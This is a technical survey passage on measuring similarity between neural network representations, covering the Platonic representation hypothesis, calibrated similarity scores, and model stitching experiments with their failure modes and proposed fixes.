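The best-known claim based on such scores is the Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network was trained on images and another on text. To test this, Huh and colleagues passed images through vision models and the images' captions through language models, then compared the two sets of vectors. They found that similarity rose with the ability of the language model. If the strongest form of the hypothesis is true, modules will need less and less conversion as they improve.

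Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment on 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 pairs of models. They identified two ways in which size alone raises the scores, one of which is width. If X and Y are independent random vectors with d numbers each, linear CKA for n inputs is roughly d / (n + d) instead of zero. With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.43 for vectors of 768 numbers and 0.89 for vectors of 8,192. Mutual nearest neighbours has a chance level of k / (n − 1), about 0.01 in this experiment, however wide the models are.

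Model depth can also inflate the reported similarity. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and the best of a thousand scores tends to be higher than the best of ten, even if all of them are noise.

The correction by Gröger and colleagues shuffles the captions, so that each image is paired with the wrong text, and recomputes the score many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. If s is the original score and τ is the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. Calibration lowered the score's correlation with language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but the correlation stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours. A version of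 CKA that uses only short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seemed to have the same inputs as neighbours, but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the original hypothesis, since matching the full geometry would imply matching neighbourhoods, but not the reverse.

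*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion confuses whether a measure is local or global with whether it depends on distances. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and disregards distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two properties, the paper introduces a global measure that disregards distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The score is the fraction of links that the two trees share. This score also rose with model capability after calibration, so the agreement is not only local.

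They then gave each shared neighbour or link less credit the more the two models disagreed about its length, using the weight

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ),

where D₁ and D₂ are the two models' distances, scaled to be comparable, and τ here sets how strict the comparison is. The stricter they made it, the weaker the agreement and the flatter the trend, both locally and globally. The same happened with video and text. What converges, on this evidence, is which inputs belong near or next to which, with much less agreement on the distances between them.

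This regularity is real, but it is less useful for joining modules than the original hypothesis would have been. A receiver typically begins by multiplying the incoming vector by fixed weights, so the distances affect its output. In the worked example, the neighbour score stayed at 1 while the receiver's performance fell to chance. A correlation of 0.85 with capability means that the score rises steadily as models improve, not that the score is high.

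### Does similarity predict a successful join?

Common similarity measures have been poor predictors of whether modules fit together. Csiszárik and colleagues (2021) found no correlation between scores such as CKA and the accuracy of joined networks. In the Pythia experiment described earlier, the vectors matched closely but the transfer failed.

The most encouraging result comes from a measure that compares predictions instead of geometry. Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, wanted to build image classifiers of intermediate size by joining the front of a small pretrained model to the back of a larger one. They attach a probe after every block of both models and train it to predict the label. For block i of the sender and block j of the receiver, they average the KL divergence between the two probes' predictions over a set of images. They then divide by the divergence between the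 receiver's own blocks j and j + 1:

Γ(i, j) = Θ(Pᵢ, Qⱼ) / Θ(Qⱼ, Qⱼ₊₁),

where P and Q are the sender's and receiver's probe predictions and Θ is the average divergence. A low value is good. It means that the two blocks support similar predictions, and that the receiver's next block does a lot of work, which Sanyal and colleagues take as a sign that it can absorb some mismatch.

They tested this on Swin, a family of image transformers in Tiny, Small and Base sizes. An earlier method, SN-Net, joins only models of neighbouring size. Sanyal and colleagues found that going directly from Tiny to Base gave up to 0.9 percentage points more accuracy for the same amount of computation. They then checked which measures would have selected the joins in that Tiny–Base set:

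| Way of choosing joins | Share of the good set recovered | Accuracy across all sizes (area under the curve) |
|---|---|---|
| KLAS | 88.9% | 0.895 |
| SN-Net's rule | 61.1% | 0.835 |
| Error of the best linear map | 33.3% | 0.764 |
| CKA | 5.5% | 0.812 |

The last column matters more, because the "good set" came partly from a rule of thumb about which blocks to connect. CKA recovered almost none of that set, yet its joins did better overall than those chosen by linear-map error. KLAS came first on both measures. It also narrowly beat a simple layer-counting rule when the researchers joined Llama language models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

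All the Swin figures come after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) of fine-tuning the joined network, including the receiver. KLAS therefore predicts which joins are easy to repair rather than which modules already fit. It also needs labels, and two blocks whose probes predict the same label may differ in everything else they encode. Neither limitation matters much when choosing which joined networks to fine-tune.

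All of these methods require running every model on the same inputs. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, 2026) avoids this by predicting similarity from the weights alone. Its system, PARIS, turns everything upstream of a given layer into a graph whose edges are labelled with the weights. Reordering a layer's neurons only renumbers the graph's nodes, so it doesn't affect the prediction. For attention layers, PARIS multiplies together pairs of weight matrices that can change with the choice of basis while their product stays the same. A second neural network, trained on many pairs of trained models, then predicts scores such as CKA or neighbour overlap, including for models outside its training set.

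Its predictions also helped identify useful places to join networks, although its training data included no results from joined networks. But it learns to predict the scores described above, so even a perfect prediction of CKA would miss the deleted neuron in the worked example. Lin and colleagues use the system to shorten the list of candidates, then fit a connecting layer and test the joined network directly.

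## Joining two frozen networks with a trained layer

Model stitching directly tests whether one network's later layers can use another network's activations after a small trained layer converts them. Each join needs its own training run, but the result is in units an engineer can use, such as percentage points of accuracy.

### The procedure and its scores

Let f be the sender and g the receiver, both already trained.

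1. Cut each network at a chosen layer, giving f_before and f_after, and g_before and g_after.
2. Freeze f_before and g_after. The joined network doesn't use the other two halves.
3. Insert a small new layer T, the stitching layer. The joined network computes g_after(T(f_before(x))).
4. Train T, and nothing else, on a set of examples.
5. Measure the joined network's accuracy on new examples and compare it with g's.

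Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as

penalty = min L(g_after ∘ T ∘ f_before) − L(g),

where L is the loss or error rate on the task, and the minimum is over all the layers T that the researcher allows. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, report relative accuracy instead, which is the joined network's accuracy divided by g's. If g scores 92% alone and the joined network scores 89%, the penalty is 3 percentage points and the relative accuracy is 89/92, or about 96.7%. A negative penalty means that g does better with the sender's front half than with its own.

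Training may not find the best T, so the measured penalty can be larger than the true one, and a bad result doesn't prove that the halves are incompatible. Relative accuracy can also be misleadingly high when guessing works well. Csiszárik and colleagues used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Always guessing the more common answer is right 80.5% of the time, which gives a relative accuracy of 87.6%.

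### Two ways to train the layer

Task loss matching trains T so that the joined network does well on the task. With hard labels, it minimises

Σᵢ CE(yᵢ, g_after(T(f_before(xᵢ)))),

where yᵢ is the correct label for input xᵢ. CE is cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. With soft labels, the intact receiver's output probabilities g(xᵢ) replace yᵢ, so T learns to make the joined network imitate g, mistakes included. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both and found that the results were highly correlated. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that the two can behave differently and treats them as separate methods.

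Direct matching uses neither the labels nor g_after. It brings T's output as close as possible to the receiver's own representation of the same input, by minimising

Σᵢ ‖T(f_before(xᵢ)) − g_before(xᵢ)‖².

If T is a matrix M, this is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. If the rows of A are the sender's representations and the rows of B are the receiver's, the best matrix is M = A⁺B, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, a generalised inverse that exists for every matrix. Adding a column of ones to A makes the map affine, so it can also shift the vectors by a constant. If M may only rotate or reflect, the best choice is UVᵀ, where AᵀB = USVᵀ is a singular value decomposition. Procrustes distance uses this matrix.

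The four photographs from the CKA example show how the two methods can disagree. The receiver's first number separates outdoor from indoor scenes, and the receiver outputs "cat" only if the second number is positive. Suppose the sender has the same two numbers in the opposite order, giving (1, 3), (−1, 3), (1, −3) and (−1, −3). Without T, the receiver treats the outdoor–indoor number as the cat–dog number and labels only two of the four photographs correctly, a penalty of 50 points. If T can be any matrix, either method can remove the penalty, for example by swapping the numbers back.

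If T is limited to rank one, it can preserve only one direction of variation. Keeping only the outdoor–indoor number gives a squared error of 4 × 1² = 4, while keeping only the cat–dog number gives 4 × 3² = 36. Direct matching therefore discards the cat–dog number, and the receiver outputs "dog" every time, for an accuracy of 50%. Task loss matching keeps the cat–dog number and gets all four right. Csiszárik and colleagues also found that task loss matching did clearly better in a ten-layer image classifier when they limited T to rank 4, 8 or 16.

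Direct matching can be too strict because it penalises errors that the receiver's later layers would discard. Task loss matching can give a misleadingly low penalty, because the trained layer T may exploit quirks in how the receiver makes decisions.

### Why the layer has to be weak

A sufficiently powerful T could do the computation that the two halves are supposed to do. Suppose f_before passes on the raw photograph and T is a copy of g_before. The joined network is then identical to g, so the penalty is zero even though f_before has contributed nothing. A powerful T could also compute the label and send g_after a stored vector that produces it. In both cases, the score would measure T's ability rather than how well the two halves fit.

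For convolutional networks, researchers therefore usually limit T to a 1×1 convolution. The representation is a grid of positions with one number per channel at each position, and a 1×1 convolution multiplies the numbers at every position by the same matrix. This T can mix channels but can't move information between positions. With 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, the matrix has 4,096 weights, whereas an unrestricted linear map over the whole grid would have about 4.3 billion. In a transformer, the equivalent is one affine map applied separately to every token (in an image model, a token represents a small patch of the image).

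To check whether even this simple layer was learning the task, Bansal and colleagues used a network with random weights as the sender. The penalty was high at later layers but low at the earliest ones, so a successful join at an early layer is weak evidence that the sender learned anything the receiver needs. They also tried retraining everything above the cut instead of fitting a small T, but this is a poor test of fit because it can fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one. Extending T's input to neighbouring positions, up to a 9 × 9 window, made little difference when the two networks differed only in their random seed.

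### The studies of 2014 and 2021

Stitching layers first appeared in work by Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. Their receiver was AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers and an error rate of 43% on ImageNet. They replaced its first layers with those of three other networks. One had also trained on ImageNet, another on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, and another on a mixture of the two. They trained T on ImageNet with hard labels. Without T, the error was above 99%. With it, the errors were as follows:

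| Last layer taken from the sender | ImageNet sender | Mixed sender | Places sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are generic and interchangeable, while the fifth is more specific to the task. Even the worst join had an error far below the 99.9% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. In a related experiment, they trained a layer to compensate for turning the photographs upside down. From the third layer on, training it on the classification task gave much better classification than training it to match the original features, although the resulting features were further from the originals.

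In 2021, two groups independently took up the method. Csiszárik and colleagues joined pairs of convolutional networks that had the same architecture and data but different random seeds. Task loss matching gave almost perfect relative accuracy at most layers of ResNet-20, a small residual network, and 80% at the worst layer. Direct matching often worked well but failed badly at several layers. It was still a useful starting point for task loss matching, which sometimes got stuck in a poor solution when T started from random weights.

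They also joined a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on CelebA. Relative accuracy fell from 99.8% at the earliest cut to 97.0% at the latest. Guessing achieves 87.6%, so the latest join kept only about three quarters of the receiver's advantage over guessing. Joins between two CelebA networks stayed above 99.8% at every cut.

Bansal and colleagues asked whether networks that perform well have similar internal representations. On CIFAR-10, they joined pairs of networks trained from different random seeds, across several architectures, including a transformer. Joining a pair at any layer raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points. Pairs trained on separate sets of images gave similar results. The researchers called this ability to be joined with little added error "stitching connectivity" and conjectured that it holds for almost all pairs of networks produced by the same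 ordinary training procedure.

Differences in training objective had surprisingly little effect. When Bansal and colleagues joined ImageNet networks trained without labels to one trained with labels, accuracy fell by at most about 5 points. Networks trained only to separate animals from objects, or with half of their labels randomised, had early layers as good as those of a normal network, but networks trained on entirely random labels did not.

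Some penalties were negative. A sender trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000, and a wide sender improved a narrow receiver, though not the reverse. A symmetric score such as CKA can't show which of two representations is better.

These results are good evidence that networks trained similarly differ mostly in ways a small linear layer can correct. The experiments covered a narrow range of cases, though. All the networks processed images, most pairs shared an architecture, and in most experiments the sender, receiver and T all learned from the same small dataset.

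### Large vision models

*Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested large general-purpose models with much less in common. DINOv2 learned from images alone and SigLIP2 from images with text. Both are 24-layer transformers. The task was to classify satellite photographs into 62 kinds of land use. With a linear classifier on their final features, DINOv2 scored 46.7% and SigLIP2 53.5%.

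The standard ways of training T did badly, especially at early cuts. With DINOv2 as the sender and a cut after layer 2, task loss matching reached only 25.1%. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the training signal having to pass back through the 22 frozen layers above T to adjust one randomly initialised layer. Direct matching made the error at the join very small, but the receiver's remaining layers could amplify it, leaving the final features much further from the receiver's own.

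Their remedy has two stages. In the first, final feature matching, T learns to reproduce the receiver's final features, without labels:

Σᵢ ‖g_after(T(f_before(xᵢ))) − g(xᵢ)‖²,

where g(xᵢ) now means the features just before the classifier. This measures errors after the later layers have acted on them, so the errors that matter most to those layers count most. In the second stage, task loss matching continues from that starting point. These are the accuracies with DINOv2 as sender and SigLIP2 as receiver:

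| Training of T | Cut after layer 2 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 25.1% | 52.6% | 62.3% | 68.6% |
| Direct matching, then task loss | 33.1% | 59.3% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| Final feature matching, then task loss | 51.7% | 61.1% | 68.0% | 71.8% |

At layer 22, the joined network scores 18 points higher than SigLIP2 alone, but most of this gain comes from T adapting to the task. T was trained on satellite photographs, and the original models were not. Mai and colleagues measured the effect of this training by inserting the same kind of layer into each model by itself, a control they call self-stitching. At layer 22, this gave 69.9% for DINOv2 and 68.9% for SigLIP2, so joining different models added about 2 or 3 points. The joined networks also beat both controls in most tests on animals, aircraft and image segmentation.

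Self-stitching also shows that T is hard to train at an early cut. With T inserted after layer 6, DINOv2 scored 41.5%, below its original 46.7%, although T could have matched the original score by leaving the signal unchanged. So a poor score at an early cut may come from a failure of training even when the representations are compatible.

Mai and colleagues conclude that such models are reliably stitchable with the right training. However, their T had two layers with a ReLU between them, which made it more powerful than the linear layers of 2021. At layer 2, with DINOv2 as sender, a linear T reached only 26.1%, against 51.7% for the two-layer T. The gap was small in the other direction (50.3% against 53.8%) and at later cuts. So at early cuts, their conclusion sometimes depends on using a nonlinear T.

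The best evidence that the trained layer T wasn't simply learning the task comes from a version trained only by final feature matching, on 1.1 million general images. With a linear classifier on top, the join from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 scored 53.8% on the satellite photographs, about the same as SigLIP2 itself. However, the cut was after layer 22, which left only two of SigLIP2's layers, so the result is little evidence about earlier joins.

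The choice of sender matters too. CLIP, an older image–text model, did worse than DINOv2 in the self-stitching control at layer 22. Joining CLIP's front half to DINOv2's back half gave 64.0%, while the reverse join gave 71.9%. Mai and colleagues suggest that CLIP's front half had discarded information that DINOv2's back half could not recover.

### Stitching in use

Some systems run several vision models in full on every image. Mai and colleagues propose sharing one model's early layers and using stitching layers to connect them to the other models' later layers. In a chatbot that uses CLIP and DINOv2, sharing 14 layers kept 84% of the benefit of the second model with 39% of its overhead. Sharing 22 layers kept an average of 45% of the benefit with about 4% of the overhead, but the benefit kept ranged from 12% to 83% across five scores. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) applies stitching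 to self-driving systems, so that a driving policy can keep working when developers update the perception module that feeds it.

Hospitals have a different reason to join models, because they often can't share patient data but can share trained networks. In *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data*, Guijt, Thierens and colleagues (2025) trained separate networks on 185 MRI scans from Leiden and 68 from Amsterdam to outline part of the bowel. They did the same with two collections of endoscopy images (1,000 and 612 frames) to outline polyps. Networks trained on one collection usually did worse on the other.

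The simplest way to combine two such networks is an ensemble, which averages their outputs. Averaging helped the party with less data but made results worse for the party with more. Guijt and colleagues therefore also connected the networks internally. At a matching pair of layers, they used 1×1 convolutions to convert each network's representation into the other's form, then averaged each network's own representation with the one converted from the other. Each network kept part of its own signal, so this is a weaker test of fit than replacing the representation entirely.

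They trained the stitching layers without labels, using a variant of direct matching. Every image enters the network twice. One copy keeps the original signal while the other may carry a converted one, and training compares them again at later layers. Errors that don't affect the later layers then count for less, as with final feature matching. This made networks with many stitching layers much more robust, but had little effect when there were only a few.

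With a well-placed pair of stitching layers, the ensemble performed nearly as well as pooling the data or using federated learning, in which the parties train one model together by repeatedly exchanging weights. The best position was generally about 60% of the way through the network. Stitching in the first 20 positions generally didn't help, and the last position was consistently the worst. On each party's own data, most methods differed little from training alone, so the main benefit was robustness to the other party's images. Running the joined system takes at least as much computation as running both networks. All the networks came from the same automated design tool, which made it easy to find matching layers.

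## How a stitched network can succeed without shared features

A stitching layer trained on the task is trained only to make the receiver give the right answers. It may do this by sending signals unlike any the receiver normally gets, or by relying on input features that the receiver never used. Several experiments since 2022 have shown that both happen easily.

### Joining layers that do different jobs

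The 2021 studies mostly joined corresponding layers, for example by using the output of one network's fifth layer to replace the output of its twin's fifth layer. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined every block to every other block. They built 16 small residual networks of 10 to 18 layers, trained them on CIFAR-10 to over 90% accuracy, and tried all 256 ordered pairs of networks.

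Accuracy was high whenever the sender's cut was proportionally deeper than the receiver's, however far apart the two were. The researchers had expected each sender layer to fit just one or two nearby receiver layers. An image could pass through nearly all of one network, enter another near its beginning, and still be classified correctly. Joins from an early sender layer to a late receiver layer were less accurate. As in Bansal and colleagues' control, senders with random weights gave low accuracy except at the earliest cuts.

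This is odd if accuracy measures similarity, because early and late layers are supposed to do different jobs. Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. The stitching layer may only have to pass on information that deep layers retain, which certainly includes the image's class and perhaps much of its detail. Or the stitching layer may produce unrealistic signals that happen to trigger the right answers, which they called the hacking hypothesis. To test this hypothesis, they measured how far the converted signals lay from the receiver's own. The distance was usually greater for stitching layers trained on the task than for those trained to match the receiver's signals directly, but the difference was too small to show whether the hypothesis was right.

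### Signals unlike the receiver's own

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found better evidence for hacking. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights. They first tested whether each similarity measure rated a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer in the same network, as any such measure should. A second, harder test was whether it rated a layer as most similar to the corresponding layer in a network trained from different starting weights. The table gives the share of layers matched correctly.

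| Measure | Same ResNet | Same transformer | Another ResNet | Another transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Accuracy after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Error of direct matching | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for the eight ResNet blocks and 8.3% for the twelve transformer blocks. Part of the failure in the top row may be noise, because most of the joins worked so well that tiny differences decided which ranked first. But we still can't use a measure to identify which layers are alike if it gives almost every pair nearly the same high score.

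The result is more telling because Balogh and Jelasity initialised every stitching layer by direct matching. For a layer joined to itself, this gives the identity map, which is already perfect. Thirty epochs of training on the task then moved the map away from the identity.

To find out where the signals had gone, they built a detector for each layer of each network. The detector is itself a full-sized classifier, but it takes the layer's activations as input instead of an image. It assigns each activation pattern a an energy score,

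E(a) = −log Σ exp(ℓ_c(a)),

where ℓ_c(a) is the detector's raw score for class c. In the first stage of training, the detector learned to classify CIFAR-10 from the receiver's genuine activations. In the second, it learned to give those activations low energy and to give high energy to activations produced by 300,000 unrelated images. Balogh and Jelasity then compared the energies of converted signals with those of genuine ones. A separation score of 0.5 means that the detector can't tell the two apart, and 1 means that it separates them completely.

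After task loss matching, the detector's score was close to 1 for most pairs of layers, except when early layers were joined to themselves or to their counterparts. A score near 1 marks signals as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the receiver processed in training. Yet the joined networks were nearly as accurate as the intact ones. With direct matching, the detector classified the signals as normal in the joins that worked well, and accuracy was low where the signals were abnormal. So the detector was not simply flagging every converted signal. The same pattern appeared in a custom network whose layers all had the same spatial size, which rules out resizing as the cause.

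The receiver can therefore give the right labels even when the stitching layer has not turned the sender's vector for an image into anything like the receiver's own vector for that image.

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching instead. They repeated Ding and colleagues' tests of whether similarity scores track the accuracy of a simple probe. Across three datasets and two architectures, the rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.98 for direct matching and 0.63 to 0.99 for CKA. Procrustes distance showed no significant relation in one case. However, Mai and colleagues showed with large vision models that a small error left by direct matching at the join can grow in the layers above it.

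Similar representations at the join don't show that two networks share a mechanism, either. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) compared digit classifiers that were statistically indistinguishable by CKA and a related measure. The classifiers still differed in how sharply their neurons were tuned, how their circuits were structured, and how well they handled unfamiliar inputs.

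### Colours, noise and birdsong

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, examined the information the sender supplies, rather than the problem of out-of-distribution signals reaching the receiver. They coloured the backgrounds of MNIST's handwritten digits so that, in one version of the dataset, each digit had its own colour, such as red for every 0 and green for every 1. A network can classify these images by colour or by shape. To control which cue each network used, they trained some senders on images labelled by colour, with random digits, and trained the receiver on images labelled by digit, with random colours.

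The receiver alone scored 97.8% on the version where colour and digit agree. When a colour-based sender was joined to it before the first residual block, the stitched network scored 99.9%. By the usual standard, the two networks are fully compatible, even though one had learned to classify colours and the other shapes.

Smith and colleagues then removed the digits from the sender's images, to rule out the possibility that shape information had leaked through the colour network. They trained a sender on plain patches of colour and joined it to a receiver trained on grey digits. They trained and tested the stitching layer on only the plain patches, so the sender had no shape information to pass on. The joined network was 100% accurate at every cut, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own digits.

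They then dispensed with the sender. For each of the ten classes they drew a random vector, added noise to it to make 6,000 samples, and fed these to the stitching layer as if a network had produced them. That worked too. They repeated it with 1,000 clusters and a standard ImageNet classifier, alongside joins between networks trained on real data:

| Sender and receiver | Cut before block 1 | Block 3 | Final layer | Receiver on its own task |
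|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise to ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet to birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Stylized ImageNet to ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

In the birdsong experiment, the receiver had learned to identify ten birds from images of their recorded songs. The sender processed photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and the stitching layer learned to convert each class into a different bird. The stitched network beat the receiver's own accuracy only at the last cut. Stitching failed in the bottom row, where the sender used Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs with their textures replaced to force a network to rely on shape. This sender had performed poorly even on its own data.

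In another experiment, which used one network and one dataset, Smith and colleagues cut a digit classifier in two and rejoined the halves through a stitching layer. They trained that layer with every label shifted by one, so that the correct output for an image of a 7 was "8". The stitched network succeeded at this task when the cut was at a later layer. The front half must represent 7s and 8s differently, since the intact network could distinguish them, but the stitching layer could still convert the representation of a 7 into one that the back half classified as an 8.

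The results also undermine Bansal and colleagues' reading of negative penalties, that a sender which improves the receiver's accuracy has the better representation. On the images where colour and digit agree, a sender trained on plain colour patches raised the digit network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, and the digit network as sender raised the colour-patch network's from 68.6% to 98.5%. By that reading, each network's representation would be better than the other's. Stitching the digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, to 99.5%, so some of the improvement came from the stitching layer itself.

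Most of these experiments, unlike ordinary comparisons, trained the stitching layer on a task that the receiver had never learned. Some of the tasks were also very easy. A sender with random weights reached 100% on the plain colour patches, so a random-sender control would have revealed the problem there. The results show that high accuracy alone can't establish that two networks trained on the same photographs share features, but they don't show that such networks fit together only by other means.

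### Why a linear map is enough

The algebra behind these results is short. Suppose that the sender's representations form K tight clusters, one for each class, with centres u₁, …, u_K. For each class k, pick any vector v_k that makes the receiver answer k. The stitching layer then needs a matrix M with

Mu_k = v_k for k = 1, …, K.

If the centres are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), such a matrix exists. One such matrix is M = VU⁺, where the columns of U are the centres, the columns of V are the chosen targets, and U⁺ is the pseudoinverse of U. An input slightly off-centre, at u_k + e, is mapped to v_k + Me. The receiver still outputs class k as long as Me is too small to move the result into another class's region.

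A sender might represent red as (1, 0) and green as (0, 1), while a receiver answers "zero" to (5, 2) and "one" to (2, 5). The matrix with columns (5, 2) and (2, 5) then turns red into "zero" and green into "one". Swapping the columns reverses the answers. The equations are the same whether the inputs were clustered by colour, shape or birdsong.

Linear independence is easy to get when the representation has more dimensions than there are classes. Ten random vectors in 512 dimensions, for example, are practically certain to be linearly independent. Classifiers tend to cluster each class more tightly in later layers, which fits the pattern that networks are easiest to stitch at late cuts. A 1×1 convolution is less flexible than the map assumed here, but the receiver's later layers can do some of the class separation.

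Smith and colleagues checked the explanation by widening the noise clusters. Increasing the radius from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered accuracy in a digit receiver from 99.7% to 96.0%. Accuracy fell as predicted, but the drop was small and they tested only one cut. They also penalized large weights in the stitching layer. A mild penalty left the join from colours to digits almost perfect, while stronger ones often damaged the colour network's join to itself as well.

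Some researchers have explained successful alignment with the Platonic representation hypothesis. Smith and colleagues reject that explanation for their own results because random noise does not model reality. The hypothesis might still be true, but a successful stitch is poor evidence for it.

### Training on inputs the sender cannot distinguish

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg propose a fix in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They start from the idea that a network's invariances reveal which cues it uses. For example, a network that classifies digits by colour represents a red 0 and a red 7 the same way, while one that uses shape does not.

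Under the forward–backward requirement, if the sender represents two inputs identically at the cut, the receiver must process the converted signal much as the intact receiver processes the inputs themselves.

1. Take a training image x and a second image x′ made of random noise.
2. Adjust the pixels of x′ over 200 steps to minimise ‖f_before(x′) − f_before(x)‖ / ‖f_before(x)‖, until the sender's representation of x′ nearly equals that of x.
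3. Do this for the whole training set, and train the stitching layer on the new images. The target is the intact receiver's response to x′.
4. Test the joined network on ordinary images, and compare its output probabilities with the intact receiver's.

The stitching layer gets almost the same vector for x′ as for x, so the joined network gives almost the same output for both. Training moves that output towards g(x′), the intact receiver's response to the artificial image, but the test compares it with g(x), the response to the real image. A good score is therefore possible only if the intact receiver also responds similarly to both images.

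Using the hard label of x as the target defeats the purpose, because the intact receiver's response to x′ never enters the calculation and the procedure reduces to ordinary task loss matching. Athanasiadis and colleagues used hard labels as a control and found that the artificial images gave results similar to ordinary stitching, so the images had kept the information the sender uses.

The main experiment used one CIFAR-10 classifier as the receiver and four senders, each less similar to it than the last: the same network, a network trained from another seed, a network that had learned its features without labels, and a network trained on images in which the colour of an added pixel indicated the class. The last of these was barely better than chance on ordinary photographs. Ordinary stitching nonetheless gave high similarity scores in the deep layers for all four. The result was the same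 with hard labels, soft labels, direct matching, and a new objective that matches the receiver's activations at every layer from the join up to the one before the classifier. So changing the objective, as Balogh and Jelasity had recommended, does not solve this problem by itself.

With the artificial images, agreement for the shortcut network quickly fell to chance. An artificial image for a cat photograph has to reproduce the sender's response to the telltale pixel, but it doesn't have to contain a cat. The intact receiver relies on the cat, so its response to such an image is a useless target for the stitching layer. As expected, agreement for the other three senders fell more steeply the more they differed from the receiver.

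Athanasiadis and colleagues also tested whether the stitching layer picks up cues that neither network had learned. The sender had been trained on ten ImageNet classes and the receiver on ordinary CIFAR-10, so the coloured pixels were new to both. They trained the stitching layer on images that contained these pixels, then measured how much agreement dropped when they moved the pixels to the wrong classes. With ordinary stitching, agreement dropped substantially, so the layer had learned to use the new cue. With the artificial images, the drop was often close to zero.

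The method also revises an earlier conclusion about robust networks, which are trained on adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations designed to cause mistakes. In 2023, Balogh and Jelasity successfully joined robust and ordinary networks and concluded that they were functionally similar. Under the stricter test, the two kinds agree much less, even on unaltered images, and pairs of robust networks agree most. This fits other evidence that ordinary networks develop their own peculiar invariances, which adversarial training reduces.

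The repair has limits. All the evidence comes from image classifiers. No independent standard of functional similarity exists to check the scores against, so Athanasiadis and colleagues could only check whether the results matched reasonable expectations. No training objective was best throughout. In a larger transformer, training with soft labels failed even to stitch a network to itself properly, although passing the signal through unchanged would have worked perfectly. The artificial images also start from noise, and two networks might respond differently to such images while using the same cues on every real photograph. A low score may then exaggerate their difference.

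### Exchanging only the part that drives behaviour

A stitch replaces the receiver's whole vector. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) exchanges only the part that affects what the network does next, and requires the exchange to work in both directions.

Most of Grant's networks perform a counting task. Each reads between 1 and 20 item symbols followed by a trigger, and must then produce the same number of response symbols. Many are recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a vector called the hidden state at each step. Suppose network 1 has read three items and network 2 has read seven. If we move only the count from network 2 into network 1, network 1 should produce seven responses.

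To find the count, the method learns a rotation for each network, Q₁ and Q₂ (each may also include a change of scale). The rotations are meant to collect everything that matters to behaviour in the first few coordinates. Let D be the matrix that keeps those coordinates and sets the others to zero. If the two vectors have equal length, the exchange gives network 1 the new hidden state

h₁′ = Q₁⁻¹[(I − D)Q₁h₁ + DQ₂h₂].

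Network 1 keeps its own values in the remaining coordinates. Training covers exchanges from network 1 to network 2, from 2 to 1, and within each network. Grant reports the accuracy of the worst direction.

This method needed about four dimensions to transfer the behaviour between two counting networks, while an ordinary stitching layer did it almost perfectly with a rank-two matrix. Grant argues that the stitching layer's task is easier because it overwrites the receiver's whole state. It needs to learn only one adequate vector for each outcome and doesn't have to reproduce the natural variation in the receiver's states. It can also use directions in the sender's vector that don't affect the sender's own behaviour.

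The method also distinguished two kinds of solution that CKA did not. When Grant compared recurrent networks with transformers on the counting task, CKA indicated considerable similarity between their hidden states, but exchanges between them mostly failed. According to earlier work, this is because the transformers recompute the count from the previous symbols at each step instead of storing a running count. In a first trial on language models with 1.5 billion parameters, exchanges worked better between two models fine-tuned to be toxic than between a toxic and a non-toxic one. But the non-toxic models did not match each other significantly better than they matched the toxic ones.

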